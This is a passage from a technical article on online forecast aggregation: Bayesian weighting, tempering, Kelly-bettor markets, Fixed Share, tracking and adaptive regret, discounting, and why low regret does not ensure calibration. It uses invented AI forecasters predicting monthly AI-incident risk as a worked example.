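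The same thing happens in published research. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a comparison of nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, in which one version had received a posterior probability of 99%. They resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the resamples, one version got more than 99%, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. In a second case, brain scans of 25 people had seemed to show with certainty which brain region receives sound first, but a noticeable share of resamples conclusively supported another region.

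Oelrich and colleagues then derived that, in linear regression, the weights swing most when the models differ widely from one another, when they are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they underestimate how much the data vary. A small set of very different models is especially prone to this. A pool of a few AI forecasters with sharply opposed views seems similar, although the mathematics for regression doesn't transfer directly. A 97% weight in such a pool is weak evidence that the forecaster who holds it understands the risk.

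### Learning rates below 1

A common protection is to raise each expert's probability to a power η below 1 before the update, so the weights move more slowly. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. With η = ½, A's lead over B after 24 months is about 5 to 1 instead of 28 to 1, and its lead over C is about 1,250 to 1 instead of 1.55 million to 1. This raises the combined forecast from 10.7% to 13.2%. In the example with experts at 40% and 60%, the chance that one of them holds more than 95% of the weight after 100 rounds falls from 48% to 13%.

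The best-known case for tempering is an experiment in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017). About half of the simulated data points were scattered around a flat line, and the other half lay exactly on it, at a single spot. All the candidate models wrongly assumed equal scatter everywhere. The flat line was still the best of them, but standard Bayes put more and more weight on complicated curves as the data grew, and its predictions had large squared errors. Tempering with a learning rate of about 0.4 fixed this.

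Each curve was poor, but the curves gained weight because a mixture of many of them reproduced the low scatter at that one spot and so had a lower log loss than the flat line. Tempering is therefore useful only for some purposes. In the first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) state that standard Bayes is fine if the goal is log loss itself, and recommend the lower rate for related tasks such as squared error. For a combiner scored by log loss, a lower rate weakens the guarantee from ln N to (ln N)/η. With three experts and η = ½, the limit rises from 1.1 to 2.2, which is a small increase to accept if people also read the weights as a ranking of the forecasters.

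Correlated errors are a separate reason to update the weights more slowly. Neyman gives the example of a patient who takes several medical tests. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, treating the tests as independent moves the patient's estimate too far. Forecasting questions can be correlated in the same way. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether one AI system causes an incident, and it does. If one question multiplies C's weight relative to A's by 6, Bayes' rule applied to all ten multiplies it by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, from a single event. Setting η = 1/10 for these questions brings the factor back to 6.

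Choosing η is harder when the overlap is unknown. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes tries a range of rates and keeps the one that would have given the lowest total loss to someone who followed a single model drawn at random according to the weights. This penalises weight on poor models even when their errors cancel out in the average. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several alternatives, including choosing the rate so that uncertainty ranges contain the truth as often as stated.

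None of them has become standard. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one recent proposal cannot distinguish between learning rates at all in a basic Gaussian model. With large samples, the predictions of many models hardly depend on the rate, so predictive accuracy does little to help choose it either (*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025)). A record of two dozen outcomes is unlikely to yield a useful estimate of η, so it is more sensible to fix a moderate value in advance.

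### Prediction markets as weighting schemes

A betting market can produce the same weights without anyone calculating them. Suppose each expert starts with a third of the money and bets all it has every month, split between "incident" and "no incident" according to the probability it gives each. A puts 10% of its money on an incident and 90% on none. The experts then divide the whole pot in proportion to what each bet on the actual outcome.

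The market's forecast is the share of the pot staked on an incident. It equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is 33.3% in the first month. A quiet month multiplies A's wealth by 0.9/0.667 = 1.35, raising its share of the money from a third to 45%, exactly its weight under Bayes' rule. After 24 months A owns 96.5% of the money.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this for bettors who follow the Kelly rule, which sets the stake to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Their bettors hold back part of their money, but end each round with the same wealth as in the pooled version. A bettor who starts with a share w of all the money and has a total log loss of L ends with a share of w × exp(market's log loss − L). No share can exceed 1, so the market's log loss is at most L + ln(1/w), which is the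 regret bound.

Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the original belief and the market price. They simulated 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread than under Bayes' rule, and the price followed a frequency that gave recent events more weight than old ones. Because the true rate in the simulation was constant, this weighting made the price needlessly volatile, but it would help if the rate changed.

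The result assumes that bettors take the price as given and don't revise their beliefs by watching one another. Real traders also bring money from elsewhere, so a rich newcomer to a market on AI incidents has a large weight from the first day. The bound allows the market to be less accurate relative to a trader who starts with little money, because ln(1/w) is larger for that trader.

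## When the best expert changes: Fixed Share and forgetting

In the invented example, C is the best forecaster after the jump, but under Bayes' rule its weight takes about 19 months to match A's, and even then B has the largest weight. Three years after the jump, the combined forecast is still only about 31%.

Bayes' rule gives this result because it assumes one expert is right for the whole sequence. Under that assumption, two years of evidence against C should take a long time to outweigh. A combiner who thinks the best expert may change needs a rule that allows for such a change.

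### The Fixed Share update

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, added a second step to the update. After the usual multiplication and rescaling, every expert gives a fraction α of its weight to the others, in equal parts. An expert with weight w after the first step then has

new weight = (1 − α)w + α(1 − w)/(N − 1) = α/(N − 1) + (1 − Nα/(N − 1))w.

The fraction α is the switching rate. When α is at most (N − 1)/N, the last term is never negative, so every weight stays between α/(N − 1) and 1 − α. With three experts and α = 0.05, that range is 2.5% to 95%.

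This floor shortens the recovery. At worst, A outweighs C by 95 to 2.5, or 38 to 1, when the rate jumps. After the jump, A's log loss exceeds C's by an average of 0.751 a month. The natural logarithm of 38 is 3.64, so C would catch up with A in weight after 4.8 months. The true figure is just over four months, because Fixed Share keeps moving weight away from A during the recovery. These are averages, and a run of quiet months after the jump would delay C's recovery.

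The order of the outcomes now matters, so suppose the second early incident falls in month 13. At the start of month 25, Fixed Share gives A 83% of the weight, B 13% and C 4%. The table shows the combined forecasts from then on, assuming losses accrue at their average rates. The true chance is 60% throughout.

| Months since the jump | Forecast under Bayes' rule | Forecast under Fixed Share, α = 0.05 |
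|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 15% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% |
| 12 | 29% | 51% |
| 36 | 31% | 54% |

C has the largest weight after five months. The forecast never quite reaches 60%, because A and B always keep some weight. Fixed Share also immediately restores 2.5% of the weight to an expert who said 0% before an event that happened, so that expert can regain influence.

### Tracking regret and adaptive regret

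Ordinary regret can't show this improvement, because it compares the combiner with one fixed expert. Tracking regret is the combiner's total loss minus that of the best sequence of experts with at most a given number of switches. In the example, the best sequence with one switch follows A for 24 months and C for the next 36. Its expected log loss is 31.2, compared with 41.4 for B, the best single expert.

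If the sequence has m stretches, and so m − 1 changes, the tracking regret of Fixed Share under log loss is at most

ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) − (m − 1) ln α − (T − m) ln(1 − α).

For N = 3, T = 60, m = 2 and α = 0.05, the four terms are 1.10, 0.69, 3.00 and 2.98, and the bound is 7.8. Fixed Share's expected loss is therefore at most 38.9, compared with about 42.5 for Bayes' rule.

The lecture notes *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) explain where such a bound comes from. A combiner could treat every possible sequence of experts as a single expert and apply Bayes' rule to all of them. Over 60 months, 357 sequences have at most one change, so the regret would be at most ln 357 = 5.9. But 481 million sequences have exactly five changes, and keeping a weight for each is impractical.

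Fixed Share gives the same forecasts as Bayes' rule applied to all 3⁶⁰ sequences of experts, with unequal starting weights. Each sequence is equally likely to start with any of the three experts. Each month it stays with the same expert with probability 95% and moves to each of the other two with probability 2.5%. The sequence "A for 24 months, then C" therefore starts with 0.043% of the weight, and the negative natural logarithm of that weight is the bound of 7.8. The calculation needs only three running totals, one per expert, because the chance of the next move depends only on the current expert.

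The bound carries over to other mixable losses. For Brier loss, the combiner uses the aggregating algorithm's forecast instead of the plain average, and the bound halves to 3.9. Without mixability, the guarantee is much weaker. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves a bound for any losses between 0 and 1. For one change in 60 months, that bound is 18.1, or 0.30 a month, so always forecasting 50% would give a better guarantee under the Brier score. The gap also widens over time, because for a fixed number of changes the bound for mixable losses grows with the logarithm of T, while the general bound grows roughly with its square root (*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, 2026).

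Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, note that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in general. They obtain smaller bounds in two easier cases, when the best sequence has small losses and when every expert's loss changes little between rounds. Their algorithms impose the floor directly, keeping every weight at or above a set minimum, rather than by sharing weight. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already shown that a floor and sharing give nearly the same guarantees.

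Adaptive regret is the combiner's loss on a chosen stretch of rounds minus the loss of the best expert on that stretch. A good algorithm keeps it low on all stretches at once, so the user doesn't have to say in advance which one matters. Adamskiy and colleagues calculated the exact worst case for Fixed Share under log loss. On a stretch that starts after the first round, it is

ln(N − 1) − ln α − (length − 1) ln(1 − α).

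For months 25 to 60 of the example, this gives 5.5, while Bayes' rule loses about 10 more than C over those months. For months 1 to 24, the first two terms become ln N, and the worst case is 2.3. The two figures add up to the tracking bound of 7.8. Fixed Share can follow a changing sequence because it does well on each stretch separately.

*Dual Adaptivity* (2025) points out that when losses are merely bounded, a single bound of order √(T log T) for all stretches is meaningless for short ones, since a stretch of √T rounds can't have a loss above √T. Over 60 months, that would leave stretches of eight months or less without any guarantee. "Strongly adaptive" algorithms therefore have bounds that shrink as the stretch gets shorter.

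### Sleeping experts and restarts

Two other ways of coping with change differ considerably from Fixed Share. The first is to restart by going back to equal weights when the old record may be out of date, but the combiner would have to know when to do this. Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri avoided this problem by starting a new copy of the base algorithm in every round and weighting the copies by their records. In the example, the copy of Bayes' rule that starts in month 25 uses no data from the first two years, so it soon does better than the older copies and gets most of the weight.

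The second approach uses sleeping experts, who make no forecast in some rounds. For each real expert and each month, the combiner adds a virtual expert who sleeps until that month and copies the real one from then on. Three experts and 60 months give 180 virtual experts, one of whom is "C from month 25". The combiner treats a sleeping expert as if it had the combiner's own loss, so the sleeping expert's weight doesn't change. The combiner's regret relative to "C from month 25" while that virtual expert is awake therefore equals its adaptive regret relative to the real expert C from month 25 on.

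Adamskiy and colleagues proved that both methods produce Fixed Share. Once two virtual experts who copy C are awake, they have identical losses, so the combiner can merge their weights and keep just one weight per real expert. Each month's newly awake virtual experts add the same small amount to all of these weights, which is the sharing step. The restart method gives the same update, with a switching rate of (N − 1)/(Nt) in round t if the copies have their usual starting weights. With three experts, that is 2.7% in month 25.

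They also proved that Fixed Share is optimal for adaptive regret under log loss. Suppose an algorithm can lose at most r more than the best expert in any single month. Every expert then needs a weight of at least e^(−r) at all times, because any of them might be the only one to give the outcome a positive probability. This leaves at most 1 − (N − 1)e^(−r) for the leader, which limits how well the algorithm can do while the leader keeps being right. Fixed Share gives the other experts exactly this minimum. For any algorithm, some version of Fixed Share, possibly with a rate that changes over time, has a worst case at least as good on every stretch.

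Giving up all guarantees before some date doesn't help much either, because it can improve the later guarantees by at most a constant. The guarantees carry over to Brier loss, but the proof that no algorithm can improve on them does not. Adamskiy and colleagues left open whether one can under Brier loss.

### Choosing the switching rate

The switching rate, α, is roughly the chance that the best expert changes from one round to the next. Someone who expects a change about every two years would set it near 4% a month. At α = 0, Fixed Share is Bayes' rule. At the largest sensible value, (N − 1)/N, Fixed Share returns to equal weights every month and is an unweighted average of the forecasts.

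The tracking bound is lowest at α = (m − 1)/(T − 1), the actual frequency of changes. For one change in 60 months, α is 1.7%, and using this rate lowers the bound from 7.8 to 6.9. A combiner who doesn't know T can let the rate decrease over time. The table gives worst-case regret under log loss for three experts and several rates. The last column shows how long C would take to catch up with A after the jump, starting from the lowest weight the rule allows.

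| Switching rate | Regret after 60 months without a change | Tracking regret with one change after month 24 | Months for C to catch A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes' rule) | 1.1 | no guarantee | 19 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| 1/t in month t | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| 1/t² in month t | 1.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

The second column shows the bound when nothing changes. At α = 0.05, it is 4.1 instead of 1.1, because the leader never has more than 95% of the weight. In the worst case, this adds −ln 0.95 = 0.051 to the loss every month for as long as the forecasting continues. The rate of 1/t² almost removes this extra loss, as Adamskiy and colleagues point out, but the algorithm reacts more slowly as the years pass. After a jump in month 200, C would take about 15 months to recover.

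In the example, the actual extra loss is lower than the bound. If the rate stayed at 10%, Fixed Share would forecast about 15%, which would add only about 0.01 a month to the log loss. But B and C both forecast more than 10% and never lose all their weight, so the combined forecast keeps overstating the risk by about half for as long as conditions are stable. Someone who uses the forecast to decide how much to spend on protection may care more about this bias than about the regret.

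At the same switching rate, a larger pool also has a lower floor, so it reacts more slowly. With 300 experts and α = 0.05, the floor is only 0.017%, and an expert in C's position could need 11.5 months to catch up.

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) derives how much a badly chosen α adds to the bound. The extra term is proportional to the number of rounds and depends on how far α is from the true frequency of changes. If a combiner sets α to 5% when the true frequency is 1.7%, this term reaches about 0.9 after 60 months and keeps growing.

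Several methods learn the rate from the data. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to do this with the same additional loss as estimating the bias of a coin from its tosses. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) runs copies of Fixed Share with different rates and combines them with Hedge, because nobody can know the right rate in advance. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) uses a trained neural network to control the sharing.

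For a short record, learning the rate is probably not worth it. Under log loss, combining five copies by Bayes' rule can add as much as ln 5 (about 1.6) to the regret, which is more than the 0.9 it could save in the example. Choosing a rate between 1% and 5% in advance is simpler, since the tracking bound hardly varies in that range.

A combiner can still check afterwards how much the choice mattered. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* describes how to find the best sequence of experts in hindsight without trying every sequence. A program works forward one month at a time and stores, for each expert and each number of changes so far, the lowest total loss of any sequence that has reached that expert with that many changes. This takes almost no computing time for a few experts and a few years of monthly data.

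### Experts who join late or return to form

New forecasters appear, and AI developers replace old models with new ones, so the pool rarely stays the same. In the sleeping-expert view, a newcomer is an expert who slept until now and enters with some share w of the total weight. From then on, Bayes' rule loses at most ln(1/w) more than the newcomer. If a fourth expert joins with a quarter of the weight, this bound is ln 4 = 1.39, and the bounds relative to the first three experts rise by −ln 0.75 = 0.29.

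Other papers treat new experts differently. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026), which studies recurring conditions, gives a new expert the median of the other experts' past losses, so the new expert starts in the middle of the ranking. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) adapts Fixed Share to a pool that keeps growing. The adapted method is meant to incur little more loss than ordinary exponential weighting until a change occurs.

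Fixed Share forgets which experts were good in the past. If the incident rate fell back to 10% after month 60, A would have to recover from the same minimum weight as an expert who had never been right. This makes little difference with three experts. With 300, A would start from a weight of 0.017%. The natural log of its weight would then gain on C's by 0.551 a month, so A would need about 16 months to catch up.

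Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, changed where the shared weight goes. In each round, their algorithm keeps 1 − α of the current weights and adds α times an average of the weights from all earlier rounds, so most of the shared weight goes to experts who did well at some point. Suppose A averaged 80% of the weight during the first 24 of 60 months and had almost none afterwards. A's average over the 60 months is 32%, so with α = 0.05 it receives at least 1.6% of the weight each month. It would then catch up in about seven months.

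A plain average of past weights needs only one running total per expert. Giving more of the shared weight to recent rounds gives better bounds, but doing this exactly requires storing every past set of weights. Robinson and Herbster's *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* presents a method that is as fast as Fixed Share and has a better bound than earlier methods with memory. It keeps a slowly changing average of past weights and shares weight towards that average.

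The savings are modest. Suppose there are 300 experts, and over 120 months the best expert changes ten times but is always one of the same three. With the best settings, the bound on log-loss regret is 97 for Fixed Share and 86 for Robinson and Herbster's method. Counting the possible sequences shows that an ideal method with unlimited computing time could reach about 56. Of that, 15 comes from identifying the three experts, 8 from choosing among them at each change and 32 from locating the changes. The fast methods with memory incur the regret of locating most of the changes twice.

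If the benchmark is a mixture of experts instead of a single one, fast algorithms may be unable to fully close the gap with ideal methods. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) studied a benchmark that switches k times between a few recurring points in d-dimensional space, such as a few sets of weights. For losses with a curvature property similar to mixability, an ideal method has regret of order d + k, while the best known fast method has regret of order dk. They proved that no fast algorithm can do much better than k√d in general, even when the benchmark alternates between just two points. The proof assumes that computers cannot efficiently detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

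### Discounting and windows

Fixed Share suits sudden changes, as in the example. When conditions change a little every month, the more common approach is to discount old losses, multiplying a loss from s months ago by λ^s, where λ is slightly below 1. Under log loss, the combiner raises each weight to the power λ, multiplies it by the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, and rescales. The discount factors add up to about 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.9 corresponds to a memory of about ten months.

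At average rates with this discount, C overtakes A about five months after the jump, much as it does under Fixed Share with α = 0.05. But C takes about 11 months to overtake B, because B's monthly loss is only slightly larger than C's.

A sliding window counts the last W months equally and leaves out earlier ones. Lengthening the window reduces noise but increases lag. While the true rate is 10%, A's forecast is exactly right, but over a 12-month window B has a lower log loss than A 11% of the time by luck. A 60-month window reduces this to 1.5%. After the true rate jumps to 60%, C takes about 5 months to overtake A with the 12-month window and about 25 months with the 60-month window. While the combined forecast lags behind a rising rate, it is also badly calibrated.

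A discounted record never contains more than 1/(1 − λ) rounds' worth of evidence, so more data does not remove the noise. *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) proves a bound for a related problem in which discounting leaves an error that does not shrink to zero however long the sequence runs. The learning rate also matters. In *Recall or Relearn?*, discounted exponential weights were tested on 400 rounds of artificial data designed to hurt them. Their regret stayed within the guaranteed limit at η = ½ for every discount factor tested, but exceeded it at higher rates.

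The combiner doesn't have to commit to one memory length. Discounted regret applies the factors λ^s to both the combiner's losses and the best expert's, so it measures recent performance. In *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025) showed that one algorithm can keep discounted regret low for a range of discount factors at once. The algorithm uses a specialised method to combine several copies of a learner, each with a different memory length.

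A year later, the same three researchers found a simpler approach. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026) proved that discounted regret relative to any fixed expert is a weighted average of the regrets on all stretches that end in the current round. An algorithm with low regret on every stretch therefore has low discounted regret for every λ. For Fixed Share with three experts and α = 0.05, their argument limits discounted regret to 4.2 under log loss with a memory of ten months. Two users who disagree about how fast AI risk is changing could rely on the same forecast.

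### Dynamic regret and the best memory length

Tracking regret counts changes, so it handles gradual drift badly. If the best weights move from A to C in 36 equal monthly steps, it counts 36 changes, though each is tiny. Dynamic regret allows the benchmark to move every round and measures its total movement, called the path length. The path length is the same whether the benchmark moves from A to C gradually or all at once.

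Fixed Share also handles this kind of movement. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that, for losses between 0 and 1, its bound depends on the total weight the benchmark shifts between experts, not on the number of steps.

For forecasts or decisions that vary continuously, Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that a simple gradient method has a dynamic regret of order P√T, where P is the path length. Later work improved this to √(PT), at first only when P was known and from 2018 even when it wasn't. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to delayed feedback by replacing T with T plus the sum of all the delays, even when outcomes arrive out of order. If each of 60 monthly outcomes arrived six months late, 420 would replace 60, making the square root about 2.6 times as large.

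Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, derived the trade-off between noise and lag explicitly. They considered a method that fits a weighted combination of the experts' forecasts to past outcomes, with a memory of h rounds. Apart from constants and smaller terms, its extra squared loss relative to a moving benchmark is at most

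dT/h + hP,

where d is the number of fitted coefficients. The first term is the noise from a short memory, and the second is the lag from a long one. Their sum is smallest when h is √(dT/P), so a benchmark that moves four times as far calls for a memory half as long.

The formula needs P, which nobody knows in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the method with 16 memory settings and treated the results as additional experts. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) describes a method that likewise chooses among windows of different lengths as it runs, and uses tracking regret to judge the choice.

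Wang and colleagues tested their approach on daily electricity demand in France from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. The pool contained seven forecasting models trained on data up to 2018, and the combiner received no information about the Covid-19 lockdown of spring 2020. Before the lockdown, the best memory length in hindsight was about 1,000 days. It fell to 44 days during the lockdown and rose to 3,300 days afterwards. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in megawatts.

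| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the seven models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| Reweighting the models and the 16 fitted combinations | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |
| Best single memory for each period, chosen in hindsight | 656 | 999 | 574 |

Before the lockdown, the combiner did better than someone who knew the best memory length for that period, and during and after the lockdown it did almost as well. This is good evidence for running several memory lengths side by side, although it comes from a single series with an outcome every day. Forecasters of serious AI incidents have far fewer outcomes to use in choosing a memory length.

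### When every expert errs in the same direction

The first row of that table also shows the limit of reweighting. When lockdown changed French demand within days, reweighting the seven models gave more than twice the error of the full method. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the pool. As Wang and colleagues explain, if all the models are off in the same direction after a change, any weighted average of them is too.

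Suppose the rate in the invented example rises again after month 60, to 80%. All three experts' forecasts are now too low. Fixed Share moves even more weight to C, as it should, but the combined forecast can't exceed C's 60%. Tracking regret doesn't reveal this problem. It stays low because no sequence of these experts does much better.

A correction has to use something other than the weights. The fitted combinations in the French test can add a constant and give some models negative weights, so their forecasts can fall outside the range of the pool. But fitting the correction requires outcomes. In that test, a 44-day memory contained 44 outcomes, and a monthly question about AI incidents would take nearly four years to produce as many. The method also gained less than 0.5% on two other datasets, where the models' errors were almost the same.

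The alternative is to add an expert whose forecasts lie outside the current range, such as one who always forecasts 90%. For one change in 60 months with α = 0.05, the addition raises the tracking bound only from 7.8 to 8.5. But someone has to guess the direction of the shared error in advance, which is difficult if the AI forecasters in the pool all rely on the same evidence.

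## Why low regret does not make a forecast calibrated

When every expert in a pool understates a risk, the combined forecast understates it too, yet regret stays near zero. Calibration error measures the understatement directly.

### Calibration error and refinement

To measure calibration, we group the rounds by the probability that the forecaster stated. Let n(p) be the number of rounds with forecast p, and f(p) the share of those rounds in which the event happened. Then

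ℓ1 calibration error = Σ (n(p)/T) × |p − f(p)|

ℓ2 calibration error = Σ (n(p)/T) × (p − f(p))²

where the sums run over all the probabilities the forecaster used. Some papers leave out the division by T and report totals.

Suppose a forecaster has made ten forecasts:

| Forecast | Rounds | Events | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 |

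The ℓ1 error is the average gap, 0.15, and the ℓ2 error is the average squared gap, 0.025. The average Brier loss is 0.225. If the forecaster had said 20% instead of 10% and 60% instead of 80%, it would have been 0.20. This remainder is the refinement, the loss that is left after a perfect relabelling:

average Brier loss = ℓ2 calibration error + refinement, or 0.225 = 0.025 + 0.20.

The refinement is the average of f(p)(1 − f(p)) over the rounds. The split comes from applying to each group the identity used earlier to show that the Brier rule is proper.

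Ten forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. Chance adds p(1 − p)/n(p) to the expected squared gap in each group, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who issued these ten forecasts would also have an ℓ2 error of 0.025 on average. If a forecaster never repeats a probability, every group contains one forecast and the ℓ2 error equals the Brier loss. Analysts therefore usually group nearby probabilities, but the result depends on where they draw the boundaries.

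The ℓ2 error can make a bias look harmless. In the last section's example, Fixed Share forecast about 15% when the true rate was 10%, which overstates the risk by half. The ℓ1 error is 0.05, but the ℓ2 error is only 0.0025.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that every proper loss splits in this way. For log loss, the calibration term is the average extra loss from stating p when the frequency is f(p). They also divide the refinement into information that the forecasts fail to convey and uncertainty that the available evidence cannot remove. Relabelling the forecasts reduces only the calibration error.

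### Regret without calibration, calibration without skill

Suppose every expert forecasts a 10% chance of an incident each month, and incidents occur in 30% of months. Any weighted average of the forecasts is also 10%, so the regret is zero. But the ℓ1 calibration error is 0.20 and the ℓ2 calibration error is 0.04. Over 60 months, someone who relied on the forecast would prepare for six incidents and face about 18. The average Brier loss is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who always says 50%.

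Now suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and the combiner always forecasts 50%. After any even number of rounds its calibration error is zero, but its forecasts don't distinguish the rounds where the event happens from those where it doesn't. Its refinement is 0.25, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no event. If one expert in the pool alternates between forecasting 0% and 100% in step with the outcomes, that expert has zero loss, and the combiner's regret is 15 points after 60 rounds.

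The same thing happens without such an artificial sequence. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half of all cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half have a 10% chance. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier loss of 0.25. Of this loss, 0.16 comes from giving both groups the same forecast, and the remaining 0.09 is unavoidable.

Regret and calibration are nevertheless related. The ℓ2 error is the combiner's average Brier regret relative to the best relabelling of its own forecasts. In the 10% example, a rival that says 30% whenever the combiner says 10% has a loss of 0.21, compared with the combiner's 0.25. Ordinary regret does not include this difference of 0.04 because the pool contains no such rival. Algorithms that force calibration keep regret low relative to all such rivals.

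### Averaging calibrated experts

The average of calibrated experts' forecasts is generally not calibrated. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two experts each see a separate signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each expert says 80% after a positive signal and 20% after a negative one, so both are calibrated. When both signals are positive, the average forecast is 80%. But each signal multiplies the odds by four, so the true odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

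| Experts' forecasts | How often | True chance | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 94% | 80% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 6% | 20% |

The linear pool, the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, is underconfident whenever the experts agree. Its ℓ2 calibration error is 0.014, compared with zero for each expert. But its average Brier loss is 0.131, compared with 0.16 for each expert, so its regret is negative even though it is less well calibrated than either expert.

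When both forecasts are 80%, changing the weights can't help, because every weighted average of them is also 80%. Hedge, Bayes' rule, Fixed Share and the aggregating algorithm all give 80%.

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that linearly combining well-calibrated experts' forecasts of quantities can only worsen calibration. For forecasts of events, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning its probabilities are not extreme enough.

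A short proof for the Brier score follows an argument in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) that covers a family of scores. Let the weights be fixed, and let D be the expected weighted variance of the experts' forecasts around their average.

1. A forecast of p implies an expected loss of p(1 − p). For a calibrated forecaster, the actual loss equals this implied loss on average.
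2. The pool's actual loss is the experts' average loss minus D, by the identity used for Hedge.
3. The pool's implied loss is the experts' average implied loss plus D, because averaging moves probabilities towards the middle, where p(1 − p) is larger.
4. The pool's actual loss is therefore 2D below its implied loss. The pool can be calibrated only if D is zero, so that the experts never disagree.

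In the example, D is 0.029. The pool's forecasts imply a loss of 0.189, but the actual loss is 0.131. Krüger calls such a forecast underconfident because it performs better than its probabilities suggest. The disagreement between forecasters that makes averaging worthwhile also makes the pool miscalibrated.

How far the pool is off depends on how much evidence the experts share. If both had seen the same signal, they would always agree, and the pool's 80% would be correct. Someone combining the forecasts can't tell from the individual forecasts how much evidence the experts share, even if they know that every expert is calibrated.

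Even when two calibrated experts give the same forecast, the event's actual frequency on those days can be quite different. In an example from *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), the days fall into three equal periods. One expert forecasts 1/3 in the first two periods and 2/3 in the last, while the other forecasts 2/3 in the first period and 1/3 in the last two. If both are calibrated, the event happens on two thirds of the days in the first period, because the second expert forecasts 2/3 only then. The first expert's forecast of 1/3 must match the average frequency over the first two periods, so the event never happens in the middle period, when both experts forecast 1/3.

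A combiner who knows which situations lead each expert to each forecast can sometimes work out the right answer. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely situations. One expert says 30% in situations 1 and 2 and 70% in situation 3. The other says 10% in situation 1 and 60% in situations 2 and 3. Since the probability averages 30% across situations 1 and 2 and is 10% in situation 1, it must be 50% in situation 2. The calibrated forecasts are therefore 10%, 50% and 70%, whereas the plain average gives 20%, 45% and 65%.

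Tang and Zhang found an efficient way to build such a combined expert if its forecasts can be partly random. If it must always give the same forecast in the same situation, the task is NP-hard even with two experts, so a fast method for large problems is unlikely to exist. A more basic obstacle for AI risk is that building the combined expert requires knowing how often each situation arises and what each expert says in it, and a few dozen past forecasts are a poor basis for estimating either.

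### Averaging overconfident experts

Averaging can instead improve calibration when the experts exaggerate. Suppose the two experts see the same separate signals as before, but say 95% or 5% instead of 80% or 20%. Each expert is badly calibrated, because they are still right only 80% of the time. But when both say 95%, the true chance is 94%, and when they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. Their overconfidence almost exactly cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces. Each expert's Brier loss rises from 0.16 to 0.18, while the pool's falls from 0.131 to 0.118.

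In practice, Hora found that equally weighted averages of overconfident experts were better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the pool grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan proved that linear pooling tends to widen the stated uncertainty. They suggest that this helps explain why the linear pool works well in applications, where individual forecasts are often too narrow.

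Averaging forecasts can also make them underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, found that averaged forecasts from several neural networks gave too low a probability to the outcome they ranked as most likely. The study attributes this to averaging, which made the forecasts more accurate but less confident.

A better score doesn't show that calibration has improved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that the average of several independent AI forecasts of the same question scored clearly better than a single forecast. Under the Brier score, averaging produces this gain whether the individual forecasts are overconfident, underconfident or calibrated.

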